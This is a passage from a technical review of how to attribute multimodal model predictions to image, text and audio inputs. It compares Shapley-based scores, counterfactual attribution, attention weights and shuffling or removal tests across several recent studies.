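$$\text{T-SHAP}=\frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T+\Phi_I},\qquad \Phi_T=\sum_{j\in T}|\phi_j|,\qquad \Phi_I=\sum_{j\in I}|\phi_j|$$

They drop the signs because they want to know whether the model uses a token, whichever way it pushes the prediction. They also want a score that doesn't depend on accuracy, since a model can rely heavily on an image and still misread it.

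CLIP, LXMERT and ALBEF are vision-language models that score how well a caption fits an image. For captions that matched their pictures, the text share was 50% in CLIP, 36% in LXMERT and 57% to 64% in four versions of ALBEF. Parcalabescu and Frank concluded that models differ in which modality they favour, whereas earlier studies had found bias in only one direction.

They considered basing the score on attention but rejected the idea, partly because attention can't be negative. In a few examples they replaced one word of a caption with a wrong one. An attention-based relevance score was similar for the right and the wrong word, whereas Shapley values could show whether the wrong word raised or lowered the match.

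Dropping the signs causes trouble when a modality has many tokens with small effects. Suppose an image has 100 tokens, half worth +0.01 and half worth −0.01, and a question has five tokens worth +0.2 each:

| | Image | Text | Image's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Sum with signs | 0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Average absolute value per token | 0.01 | 0.2 | 5% |

If the effects add up, replacing the whole image would leave the score unchanged, so the signed sum matches the removal effect and the 50% is misleading. Signed sums can also mislead, because an image with one region worth +2 and another worth −2 also gets zero, even though both regions strongly affect the score in opposite directions.

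The small values may just be sampling error. An image-caption pair has around 40 tokens, which makes about a trillion possible combinations, and Parcalabescu and Frank sample about 80 of them. A token that the model ignores will therefore usually get an estimate slightly above or below zero. If the standard deviation of this error is 0.0125, the estimate's average absolute value is 0.01, so 100 ignored tokens would look just like the image in the table.

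Parcalabescu and Frank write that such fluctuations average out over a dataset. Signed errors do, but errors in absolute values accumulate because absolute values are never negative. Parcalabescu and Frank reduce the problem by cutting the image into about as many patches as the text has tokens, typically 16. The errors then inflate both modalities to a similar degree, which pulls the share towards 50% and makes a "balanced" result harder to interpret.

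Because the two shares always add up to 100%, they also don't show how much the inputs matter in total. A version of ALBEF fine-tuned to answer questions had a text share of 62% even though it rejected every correct caption in a benchmark of subtle caption errors.

Pollard and Wray propose the per-token average, the last row of the table, to stop long modalities from dominating. They applied both this average and the absolute sum to multiple-choice questions about videos, counting each frame, and each word of the question and the answer options, as one feature. For VideoLLaMA3 on 50 questions about first-person videos, absolute sums gave the video 0.30, the question 0.14 and the answer options 0.56. Per-feature averages instead put the question above the video, with 0.40 for the question and 0.14 for the video.

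Their masking results favour summing the attributions over averaging them. Accuracy fell by 26 percentage points without the video, 6 without the question and 48 without the answer options. The average measures how much a typical frame matters, so it can be small even when the 180 frames together matter a lot. In the constructed example, averaging would still give the image 5% if each of its 100 tokens were worth +0.01 and the image supplied half of the score.

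*MultiSHAP* (2025) computes a signed interaction for each pair of an image patch and a word. A positive value means the two contribute more together than separately, and a negative value means they conflict or repeat each other. This keeps the information MM-SHAP discards, but it produces a matrix rather than a single share per modality.

### What replaces a missing modality?

A Shapley value depends on what replaces the inputs that are left out. Suppose every clip in a dataset has the same background hum, with a loudness of 3, and a model adds twice the loudness to its score. The hum's Shapley value is 6 if silence replaces it, and zero if the average loudness or another clip's hum replaces it. All three values are correct, but the first measures the effect of having any hum at all, while the others measure the effect of any difference between this clip's hum and a typical one.

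Zeros have another drawback, which is that a neural network may never have been given an input of all zeros and may respond to it strangely. In *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) measured how much this matters in their models, which predict the survival of people with brain tumours from microscope slides and gene activity. For the same cross-attention model and the same patients, the interaction share was 3.0% when they replaced a modality with its average, 3.5% when they used another patient's data, and 12.1% when they used zeros. They conclude that high interaction scores in other work may be artefacts of how the modality was replaced.

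Wenderoth and colleagues replace a modality's input with one from another sample. This keeps each modality realistic but can produce odd pairs, such as a picture of a dog with the sound of a vacuum cleaner. The result then partly reflects how the model responds to the mismatch.

The replacement also determines whether a missing modality can get credit. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, calls such credit "phantom attribution". The study used complete records from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment to predict who would develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. Kamalov hid every subset of four expensive types of test, filled the gaps in five ways, and computed Shapley values with each modality as one player. The hidden modalities received 12% to 23% of the total attribution, depending on the filling method, and 28%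 to 45% when all four were hidden.

These percentages depend on the reference, as Kamalov acknowledges. If the average fills in for the hidden test's value and is also the Shapley replacement, then "present" and "absent" are the same input and the test gets exactly zero credit.

Kamalov argues that a faithful attribution should give no credit to an absent modality, since it carries no information about the patient. But a model can respond to the placeholder for a missing modality, and an attribution that credits the placeholder then describes the model accurately. It would still be a mistake to tell a doctor that the credit came from a brain scan when the scan was missing.

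### Counterfactual Modality Attribution

Hasić and colleagues' Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA) tailors the replacement to each input. It searches for a small edit to the image and text that changes the predicted class, then uses the edited versions as the replacements.

Two diffusion models, which generate data by gradually undoing corruption, propose the edits. The text model swaps whole sentences or lines of a record for plausible alternatives. The image model adds noise to the whole picture or a window within it, then removes the noise step by step. The search runs many candidates in parallel and repeatedly favours those that lower the classifier's probability for the original class. It needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients.

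CMA accepts a candidate if the predicted class changes and the new class stays the same across several random reconstructions of the edited image. It keeps the accepted candidates closest to the original, up to a set number. If no candidate passes, it uses the one that lowered the score most and flags the search as failed.

The attribution then uses the log-odds of the original class for four combinations of original and edited inputs. In a constructed example, the log-odds are 4 for the original pair, 3.5 with only the text edited, −2 with only the image edited, and −3 with both edited:

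$$\Phi_I=3.5-(-3)=6.5,\qquad \Phi_T=-2-(-3)=1,\qquad \Phi_{IT}=4-3.5-(-2)+(-3)=-0.5$$

The three terms add up to 7, the full difference between the original and the edited pair. Dividing each term's absolute value by their total of 8 gives shares of 81% for the image, 13% for the text and 6% for the interaction. InterSHAP uses the same three terms for two modalities but replaces the inputs differently.

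### When only one modality decides

The main test used coloured handwritten digits, each paired with a text record containing a number. Hasić and colleagues trained one classifier to predict the digit in the image and another to predict the number in the text, both on top of the vision-language model Gemma-3-4B. They sampled the digit and the number independently, so each classifier had one modality that was irrelevant to its task.

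The text classifier was right on every test input, so its predicted label cannot have followed the image. The image classifier was right on 95.4%, so the text could have influenced some of its errors.

The table shows results for 100 inputs per classifier. A method gets an input right if it gives the larger share of the attribution to the modality that determines the label.

| Method | Image's share when the image decides (%) | Inputs right (%) | Image's share when the text decides (%) | Inputs right (%) |
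|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 83.9 | 94.3 | 77.3 | 12.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 63.1 | 99.7 | 51.6 | 40.0 |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0 | 28.0 | 35.4 | 97.0 |
| EAGLE | 55.9 | 67.7 | 30.7 | 93.7 |
| MultiViz | 51.7 | 57.3 | 26.5 | 100.0 |
| InterSHAP | 91.2 | 100.0 | 2.0 | 100.0 |
| CMA | 87.7 | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for pieces of the input by running the model on randomly masked copies of it. EAGLE searches for the evidence that is sufficient and necessary for an output, and MultiViz combines several analyses of single modalities and their interactions.

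Input times gradient assigns about 80% of the attribution to the image, whichever modality determines the answer. Its 94% accuracy on the image task therefore doesn't show that it can identify the relevant modality, because always choosing the image would score 100% on that task and 0% on the text task. Averaged over the two tasks, its accuracy is 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, compared with 70% for KernelSHAP and 63% for MM-SHAP.

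All seven methods correctly gave the image a larger share for the image classifier than for the text classifier. The difference was 7 points with input times gradient, 10 with MM-SHAP, 12 with KernelSHAP and 25 with both EAGLE and MultiViz, compared with 89 with InterSHAP and 83 with CMA. So a weak method may still detect that one model uses the image more than another, even when its figure for a single model is badly wrong.

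KernelSHAP and MM-SHAP both estimate Shapley values, yet KernelSHAP favours the image and MM-SHAP the text. The difference must come from how they divide, mask and add up the inputs rather than from the Shapley formula. Hasić and colleagues didn't vary these choices one at a time, but InterSHAP's perfect score suggests that scoring each modality as a unit matters a lot. If a model ignores the text, swapping all of it at once changes nothing, and there are no small errors to add up. InterSHAP's result also shows that the dominant modality can be identified without searching for counterfactual edits.

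Treating modalities as units doesn't help if the method measures the wrong output. SHAPE, which computes Shapley-based scores from accuracy over a whole dataset, attributed 88% to interaction for the image classifier, though the task required none. Wenderoth and colleagues also found that SHAPE gave an interaction of 16.5% for a network that needed only one modality. They explained this by how SHAPE masks inputs and sets its baseline.

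The perfect scores warrant some caution. With 100 inputs, a method that fails 3% of the time could still get every one right by luck. The reported variation covers three runs of each explanation method, not repeated training of the classifiers. Hasić and colleagues also designed the benchmark for their own method. It contains only the extreme cases, so a method could identify the sole source of information every time and still be poor at telling a 60–40 split from a 40–60 one.

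The comparison also leaves out raw attention. Gemma's attention weights might have done better or worse than input times gradient on these inputs, so the experiment can't show that Shapley methods beat attention when one modality is irrelevant.

### Planted shortcuts

A second set of experiments examined models misled by an irrelevant detail. Hasić and colleagues put a small marker in the corner of some digit images, always from class 0, and gave some text records a "Site:" line that revealed the label. Each shortcut appeared in 2% of inputs. They also stamped a hospital's initials on 6% of the images in a collection of 2,182 chest X-rays with reports, always with the label "abnormal". They then tested the classifiers on inputs where the shortcut contradicted the real evidence and kept the cases where the classifier followed the shortcut.

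The attributions correctly shifted toward the input that contained the misleading cue. On X-rays without the stamp, the report got 72% of the attribution and the image got 19%. With the stamp, the image got 78%. The digit marker raised the image's share from 40% to 75%, and the "Site:" line raised the text's share from 41% to 73%. The image's large share with the stamp or marker correctly explains the model's behavior, even though the model was misled.

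The share alone doesn't reveal the problem, because a high image share would be perfectly proper for a clear X-ray. Hasić and colleagues therefore compare each input's three signed terms with those of a reference group and flag unusual combinations. The AUC in the table measures how well this separates shortcut cases from normal ones:

| Method | AUC, digits | AUC, X-rays | Overlap with digit marker | Overlap with "Site:" line | Overlap with X-ray stamp |
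|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.713 | 0.460 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.774 | 0.655 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.438 | 0.360 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| EAGLE | 0.808 | 0.995 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| MultiViz | 0.681 | 0.675 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| InterSHAP | 0.985 | 1.000 | – | – | – |
| CMA | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The last three columns show how well the region each method highlights matches the planted detail, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. InterSHAP has no entries because it scores only whole modalities. Its detection is as good as CMA's, so the counterfactual search adds only the location. A doctor could look at the edit and see that removing the stamp changes "abnormal" to "normal". The search takes 45 to 71 seconds of computing per input.

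The groups in this test were very small, with at most 15 inputs each for digits and 10 for X-rays, so the difference between 0.987 and 0.985 is not meaningful. At a threshold that raised no false alarms, CMA flagged all of the image shortcuts and 74% of the text shortcuts. Compact markers also suit a search that edits one window at a time, and a shortcut spread over the whole image, such as a particular scanner's contrast setting, might be much harder to locate. A shortcut present in half of the training data would look typical, so the comparison with a reference group could miss it.

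Hasić and colleagues also applied CMA to a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, on 47 dermatology cases with a photograph and a description. The text's share rose from 30% for the shortest descriptions to 53% for the longest, while the image's share fell from 42% to 16%. They conclude that CMA correctly measured the model's growing reliance on text. That is plausible, but nobody knows the true shares for this model, and longer descriptions also give the search more sentences to edit.

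### Degrading one modality step by step

The last experiment comes closest to the noisy inputs of *RollingQ*. Hasić and colleagues corrupted one modality in steps of 10%, replacing image pixels with the background colour or masking text tokens. As the corruption increased, the corrupted modality's share fell to zero and the intact modality's share rose.

At the end of that curve, every pixel is background, so the original and edited images are identical and swapping them can't change the output. In the notation above, $v(\{I,T\})=v(\{T\})$ and $v(\{I\})=v(\varnothing)$, which makes both the image's term and the interaction zero. The text is therefore guaranteed to get 100% as long as editing it changes the score, even if the model's prediction is wrong. Hasić and colleagues point this out and describe the curves as evidence of sensitivity to corruption, not of faithfulness.

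Part of the decline before the end point may also result from the test's design. If the same half of the pixels is blank in both versions of the image, the model has fewer differences to respond to.

The curves also don't cover random noise, which was the problem case for attention. The noise in *RollingQ* affected predictions, so a faithful attribution should give it a substantial share. Blank pixels and masked words can't test whether it does. A suitable test would take a classifier known to react to random noise, add noise to one modality, replace it with clean data or a different noise sample, and check whether the attribution matches the change in output.

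## When does a noisy or irrelevant modality really change the prediction?

A large attribution to a noisy or irrelevant input, such as the static soundtrack on the dog clip, may be wrong, or it may correctly reflect that the input misled the model. Removing or replacing the input and checking whether the prediction changes shows which. The same test can reveal that an input with a small attribution affects the prediction.

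| | Answer stays the same without the input | Answer changes without the input |
|---|---|---|
| Large attribution | Misleading explanation | Faithful explanation, possibly of a misled model |
| Small attribution | Faithful explanation | Influence that the explanation misses |

A changed answer shows only that the input possibly misled the model, because the new answer may be better. A noisy soundtrack, for example, may still contain a few audible words that the model should use. The input misled the model only if it made the model's answers worse.

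### Irrelevant text and misleading text

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 15 vision-language models on multiple-choice questions that need only one modality. Some asked what an image shows, and others were text questions about science or general knowledge. Cai and colleagues added text to the image questions, either unrelated scientific facts or a description that falsely linked a wrong option to the image. They paired the text questions with random pixels, a plain black or white image, or an unrelated photograph.

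The table shows the accuracy (%) of seven of the models. The first three columns are for Mini-ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, and the last three are for OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions.

| Model | No added text | Unrelated facts | Misleading description | Random pixels | Black image | Unrelated photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 92.0 | 87.1 | 13.6 | 50.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 |
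| InternVL2-2B | 91.9 | 88.6 | 25.5 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 36.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.3 | 93.4 | 43.5 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 56.4 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 93.0 | 81.6 | 50.9 | 44.7 | 45.6 | 39.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 95.6 | 94.1 | 73.0 | 65.9 | 68.0 | 63.8 |
| LLaVA-Next-110B | 98.4 | 98.3 | 93.3 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99.3 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 85.7 |

Across all 15 models, the median drop on Mini-ImageNet was 0.5 points with unrelated facts and 14.7 points with a misleading description. Cai and colleagues call both "modality interference", but they are different problems. An unrelated fact gives no reason to choose any option, whereas a false description bears on the question, and a model that follows it is relying on the wrong source. InstructBLIP-7B's fall to 13.6% therefore shows that it favors text over images, not that it can't ignore irrelevant text. Whether a model should rely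 on such descriptions depends on where they come from, since people usually describe their own pictures correctly.

The photographs had a smaller but very consistent effect. On both text benchmarks, all 15 models did worse with the photograph than with any of the other three images. On OpenBookQA, the median drop was 2.1 points relative to random pixels and 4.4 relative to a black image. Cai and colleagues treat random pixels as the undisturbed condition and report no run without an image, so their results don't show how adding an image at all affects performance.

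Screenshots of phone apps lowered scores more than photographs did. On OpenBookQA, screenshots reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 62.4% to 50.2% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 85.9% to 69.3%. Screenshots usually contain readable words, which may make them harder for the models to ignore when answering a text question.

Cai and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with further training. They fine-tuned several of the models on clean and tampered versions of the same questions and penalised any difference between the two outputs. They searched for small changes to the irrelevant modality's vectors that would hurt the prediction most, and trained on those too. After this training, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on Mini-ImageNet with a misleading description rose from 43.5% to 98.7%.

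That figure overstates the method's benefit, because the training included the same dataset and the same kind of false description. On Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes that was not part of the training, accuracy with a misleading description rose from 31.0% to 69.0%, still 23 points below the 92.1% the trained model reached without one. On OpenBookQA, the trained model scored 81.0% with an unrelated photograph, up from 56.4%, but its score with random pixels also rose, from 62.4% to 81.8%. Most of the gain with the photograph came from getting better at the questions. Resistance to the photograph accounts only for the narrowing of the gap between the two conditions, from 6.0 points to 0.8.

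### Accuracy can hide changed answers

Cai and colleagues define the effect of tampering as a change in the model's answer, but their tables report accuracy. A drop in accuracy gives only a lower limit on the share of answers that changed. When InstructBLIP-7B loses 78.4 points, at least 78.4% of its answers must have changed. A drop of 0.5 points could mean that almost no answers changed, or that many changed and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

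Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, measured both quantities. They gave audio-language models written questions together with five seconds of silence, synthetic noise or an everyday sound. With $n_{cw}$ for the number of answers that went from correct to wrong, $n_{wc}$ for the reverse and $N$ for the number of questions,

$$\text{influence rate}=\frac{n_{wc}+n_{cw}}{N},\qquad \text{change in accuracy}=\frac{n_{wc}-n_{cw}}{N}$$

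Qwen2.5-Omni-3B answered 79.15% of a set of school maths problems correctly, both without audio and with silence. Yet adding silence changed whether the answer was correct for 10.2% of the problems (the influence rate), with about 5% going from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Noise did more harm to Phi-4-multimodal on a set of science questions, lowering its accuracy from 78.8% to 74.4%. The influence rate was 16.6%, which implies that 10.5% of answers went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right.

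Silence may change answers without the models treating it as evidence, because any small disturbance can change the final answer when a model writes out a solution in many steps. Swapping silence for noise, neither of which carries information, changed the correctness of 5.7% of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's maths answers. Taking a majority vote over eight attempts lowered the influence rate of silence from 10.2% to 4.3%. Li and colleagues didn't measure how many answers flip after a harmless change to the text, such as an extra line break, so we don't know how much of the influence is specific to audio. The rate rose with longer and louder noise, which suggests that some of the influence is specific to audio.

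### Which answers flip

In *MoGround*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took more care to ensure that the extra input was irrelevant. They wrote questions about captioned photographs, charts, paintings and medical scans. They kept an image question only if an AI model could answer it from the image, with or without the caption, but not from the caption alone. In a sample that two people checked by hand, this held for about 97% of the questions.

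They then measured how often seven open models answered correctly from the image alone but wrongly when the caption was added. The rate ranged from 3.4% for InternVL3-8B to 13.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. It always fell when they replaced the caption with other text of the same length, so the caption's content matters as well as the longer prompt.

This rate counts correct answers that became wrong but not wrong answers that captions corrected, so neither 3.4% nor 13.6% is a loss of accuracy. By the same measure, silence changed about 6% of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's correct maths answers to wrong ones without lowering its accuracy. However, Zhou and colleagues read each answer directly from the probabilities of the four options, which leaves less room for random drift than a long written solution does.

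The correct option's lead in score before the model received the caption was a good predictor of which answers would flip (an AUC of 0.87 on these questions). Suppose a caption adds 0.5 to the score of a wrong option. The answer flips if the correct option was ahead by 0.3 but stays the same if it was ahead by 3, even though the caption changed the scores by the same amount. Counting changed answers therefore misses the caption's influence on easy questions.

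This probably explains why irrelevant images flipped at most 0.5% of the answers to the text questions in the same set. The models got at least 99% of those questions right, by wide margins. On exam-level reading questions, irrelevant images flipped between 0.7% and 8.8% of the answers.

Noise in the relevant modality makes a model more likely to be misled by the irrelevant one. When Zhou and colleagues shrank the images step by step, the models became worse at answering from the image alone, and the captions turned more of their remaining correct answers wrong. A blurred image can thus lead to a wrong answer even if it doesn't favour that answer, because it leaves less evidence to outweigh the caption.

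Stronger models are less susceptible but not immune. On a harder set of 125 captions, which a person wrote to steer the model towards a wrong option, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had flip rates of 9.1% and 11.7%, against an average of 27.4% for the open models. Because the set is small, the Gemini and Claude rates each reflect only roughly 10 to 14 flipped answers.

None of these three experiments compared the changed answers with an attribution. But they show that irrelevant inputs can change predictions, so a large attribution to such an input isn't necessarily a mistake.

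### Speech recognition at −10 decibels

Audio-visual speech recognition has the opposite gap, with detailed attributions but no matching removal test under noise. In *Dr. SHAP-AV*, Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026) studied six systems that transcribe speech from the sound and the speaker's lip movements. For each piece of text a system produced, they estimated a Shapley value for every audio and video token, replacing left-out tokens with zeros, and then summed the absolute values for each modality.

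On clean recordings of TED talks, the audio's share was 63% to 73% for most of the systems. Cappellazzo and colleagues then added babble, the sound of many people talking at once, at a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 decibels, which means the noise had ten times the power of the speech. The audio's share fell, but only to between 38% and 46% in most systems. In Auto-AVSR, it stayed near 57% at every noise level.

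Cappellazzo and colleagues call the systems' continued reliance on audio in such heavy noise a persistent audio bias, because they expected the systems to depend almost entirely on the lips. They suspect that the decoder, which writes the text, keeps attending to the audio regardless of its quality. Ni and colleagues found something similar in their audio-visual classifier, but Cappellazzo and colleagues didn't measure attention weights to test their explanation.

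Nobody knows what the right share would be, so we can't call 38% to 46% a bias. The right share depends first on how much speech survives the noise. In *Robust Self-Supervised Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, Shi, Hsu and Mohamed (2022) tested AV-HuBERT, one of the six systems, with and without the video. The table shows word error rates (the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken) at −10 decibels.

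| Noise at −10 dB | Audio only (%) | Audio and video (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Babble | 97.5 | 34.9 |
| One other speaker | 81.7 | 11.4 |
| Music and natural sounds | 38.7 | 9.7 |

With music or natural sounds as the noise, AV-HuBERT still got most words right from the audio alone, so a large audio share would be reasonable there. In babble, the audio alone was nearly useless, so the case for calling a large audio share a bias is much stronger.

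An audio signal that is useless alone may still help distinguish words that look alike on the lips. "Pat" and "bat" look almost the same, but a faint trace of the voice could separate them. *Deep Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2018) reports a less extreme example, in which audio with babble noise gave about as many errors as lip reading alone, but combining the two worked much better than either.

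Training also affects what a model can extract from noisy audio. Shi and colleagues trained a smaller version of AV-HuBERT with and without noise added to the recordings. Using audio alone, the model had an average error rate of 33.3% with noise training and 46.3% without it, across all noise types and levels. The right share for audio can therefore differ between two models given the same recording.

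### Is the audio share itself too high?

The way Cappellazzo and colleagues calculate the share may also inflate it. They sum absolute values, which turns random estimation errors into apparent contributions, as with the ignored image tokens in the discussion of MM-SHAP. They used 2,000 samples per estimate because fewer samples gave more variable results, particularly in heavy noise, the condition that produced the disputed figures. Two ways of sampling gave similar shares, but both used the same number of samples and summed absolute values, so both results could be inflated in the same way.

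The clean recordings offer a rough check. When Cappellazzo and colleagues removed the video from clean speech, error rates barely changed. Removing the audio raised them ten- to a hundredfold in most systems, and the four systems not trained on lips alone failed almost completely. For those four, the video seems to add little with or without the audio. If a system scored 0 with neither modality, 0.1 with video alone, 3.0 with audio alone and 3.1 with both, the video's Shapley share would be about 3%, counting each modality as one unit. Yet the method gave the video 27% to 37% in most of the systems.

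A modality can evidently get about a third of the attribution even when removing it makes almost no difference, so a 40% share for noisy audio is weak evidence that the system depends on the audio. This doesn't prove that the method is wrong. Its samples remove only some of the audio tokens, and the video may help fill the gaps. Error rates can also change differently from the probabilities behind the Shapley values.

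The zeros add the uncertainty described earlier, since a model may respond unpredictably to an input it never received in training. Makino, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Network Transducer for Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, tested an audio-visual speech recogniser without audio. Its error rate on clean recordings was 98.8%, compared with 48.5% for a model trained on lips alone. When they left out the audio in 30% of the training examples, the error rate on the same test dropped to 50.3%. Most of the original loss in accuracy therefore came from the model's inability to work without audio, rather than from the loss of information that the lips couldn't supply.

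The audio share also doesn't measure whether the audio helped. At −10 decibels, the audio share of Whisper-Flamingo, another of the six, was between 38% and 45% whether it transcribed the recordings well or badly. On recordings from BBC programmes, its audio share was 88%. Cappellazzo and colleagues think this is probably because its video network was fine-tuned on TED talks and not on the BBC recordings, so it was poorly suited to them. If so, the system may have relied on bad audio because its video input was even less useful, which is not obviously a bias.

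A removal test at −10 decibels would settle the matter, but Cappellazzo and colleagues report one only for clean speech. If errors fall when a different stretch of babble replaces the noisy speech, the remaining speech was misleading the system; if they rise, it was helping. If the transcript stays the same, the system was not using whatever speech remained, though the babble itself could still be affecting the output. Comparing the system with one trained to work from lips alone would show whether it would perform better without the audio.

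### Large effects behind small attention weights

Attention sinks receive a lot of attention and often have little effect. Inputs that receive little attention can also have a large effect, which is more dangerous for anyone who uses attention to look for interference.

*Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) added up to five images that didn't contain the answer to questions about a single image. Across three vision-language models and five benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one distractor and 13.3 points with five. Black images of the same size lowered it by only 0.9 and 3.2 points, so most of the drop came from the distractors' content rather than the extra tokens. Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B which image to use recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points it had lost.

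The attention of the token that produces the answer was a weak sign of this. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an average of 3.6% of that token's attention went to all images combined when there were no distractors, and 5.1% when there were five. Written reasoning may be no better a sign. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models mentioned visual distractors in only about a quarter of their reasoning texts.

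Huynh and colleagues blocked attention in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find how distractors change its answers. They used 2,323 questions that the model had answered correctly without distractors but wrongly with five. Blocking the direct path from the distractors to the answer token corrected 3% of these answers. Blocking the paths from the distractors to all text tokens corrected 47%, and made wrong only 5% of the answers that had stayed correct despite the distractors. Most of the correctable effect therefore passed through the other text, including the question. The question's tokens took in information from the distractors, and the answer token then attended to the question.

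This shows up to some extent in the attention weights of the question tokens, but not in those of the answer token. With one distractor, the relevant image received 57% to 66% of the question tokens' attention to images, and with five it received 23% to 39%.

A small constructed case has the same structure. The answer token gives a weight of 0.04 to the relevant image, 0.01 to a distractor and 0.95 to the question. Each input's value has an effect on the lead of the correct answer over its closest rival, which is 5 for the relevant image and −5 for the distractor. The question's effect would be 0.3 by itself. But in an earlier layer the question gave the distractor a weight of 0.10, and the distractor's value there had an effect of −6. That changes the question's effect by −0.6, to −0.3. The lead is then

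$$0.04\times 5+0.01\times(-5)+0.95\times(-0.3)=0.20-0.05-0.285=-0.135$$

and the model gives the wrong answer. Setting the answer token's weight on the distractor to zero raises the lead only to −0.085, so the answer is still wrong. Blocking the earlier path from the distractor to the question raises it to 0.435, and the answer is right. On a plot of the answer token's attention, the distractor that caused the mistake has a share of 1%.

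## Which checks reveal a misleading attribution?

Researchers check attributions mainly by changing the input to see whether the attribution and the output change together, or by changing the model to see whether the attribution changes too. Any of these checks can reject a good explanation or accept a bad one.

### Replacing a modality with noise

The simplest check is to replace one modality with random noise and record the attribution and the output before and after. Noise carries no information about the answer, so the attribution to that modality should fall. When Ni and colleagues replaced the audio with noise in their audio-visual classifier, the audio kept most of the attention.

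That result alone doesn't show that the attention weights are misleading, because the classifier may rely on noise as heavily as it relied on the clean soundtrack. A constant share would then be accurate, even though the model is bad. One way to check is to replace the noise with other random samples of noise. If the score for the predicted class varies between samples, the noise is affecting the prediction. If the score is steady, the details of the noise don't matter, but the classifier could still be treating any static as evidence for "vacuum cleaner". Replacing the noise with ordinary soundtracks from other clips would reveal that.

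Corrupting a modality in steps shows how much corruption it takes for the output to start to degrade, and whether the attribution changes at the same point. The result at full corruption can mislead, because a completely blank input can force the attribution to zero, as in the corruption curves of Hasić and colleagues.

Corrupting one modality can also reveal how much the model uses the other. *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) studies a model that counts the people in an image with the help of a sound recording. The model's score is 100 minus its average percentage error. With high-quality images, taking away the audio's information lowered the score from 77.7 to 73.9. With low-quality images, the paper reports a drop of 9.9 points, but its scores of 72.5 and 66.6 differ by only 5.9, so one of these numbers must be wrong. Either way, the audio mattered more when the image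 was poor, and an attribution for this model should reflect that.

### Shuffling a modality across samples

To take away a modality's information, Gat and colleagues keep an example's other modalities and swap in this one from a randomly chosen example. The perceptual score of modality $m$ is the resulting loss of accuracy, divided by a normalising factor $Z$:

$$P_m=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shuffled }m}}{Z}$$

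$Z$ is either the model's own accuracy or the gap between 100% and the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. For example, in a balanced two-class task, a perfect model that depends entirely on the audio falls from 100% to 50% when the audio is random. Its perceptual score is 50% if $Z$ is the model's accuracy and 100% if $Z$ is the gap. The score can be negative if the modality was harming the model.

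LXMERT, a vision-language model that Parcalabescu and Frank also studied, correctly answered 69.0% of a standard set of questions about photographs. Shuffling the images reduced this to 36.5%, and shuffling the questions reduced it to 27.4%. Always guessing the most common answer would score 31.4%, so LXMERT did worse with unrelated questions than it could have done with none. The drop in accuracy from shuffling the questions therefore includes harm from the substitute question as well as the loss of the original.

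Shuffling the images can expose a shortcut if a model's accuracy barely falls. On a version of the benchmark designed to penalise guessing from the question, a model called CSS had the highest accuracy of the three tested. Yet shuffling the images lowered its accuracy on yes/no questions only from 83.1% to 82.5%. Gat and colleagues suspected that CSS owed its lead to extra training examples that had changed the balance of "yes" and "no" answers. They trained an older model on the same examples, without modifying any image or question, and its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, almost equal to CSS's 57.9%. An attention heatmap for one of those yes/no questions would still highlight part of the image, because the model must assign its attention weights somewhere in the image whether or not the answer depends on it.

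Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, applied the same idea to 23 multiple-choice benchmarks for vision-language models. They ran each benchmark with the original image-question pairs, with only the images shuffled, with only the questions shuffled, and with both shuffled. The answers came from a majority vote of three models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters.

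Only four of the benchmarks seemed to require both inputs. On AI2D, which asks about diagrams, the models beat the fully shuffled baseline by 35 points even with an unrelated image. On MMBench, a general test, they beat the baseline by 41 points with an unrelated question, probably because they could pick the option that best matched the picture. Averages also hid differences between types of question within a benchmark. COCO was one of the four, but its questions about relative location were often easy to answer without the right image.

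These results limit what we can conclude about a model from a small drop in performance. If the question alone gives away the answer, shuffling the images will lower performance only slightly, even for a model that uses images well when it needs them.

A random substitute can also come from an example with the same label. In the dog clip, another dog's bark would support the right answer, while a violin would work against it. Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, point out that these effects can cancel when averaged and propose separate scores for substitutes from the same class and from other classes. A classifier that recognises dogs from any bark should lose little when the substitute is another bark and a lot when it comes from another class.

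### When the modalities are redundant

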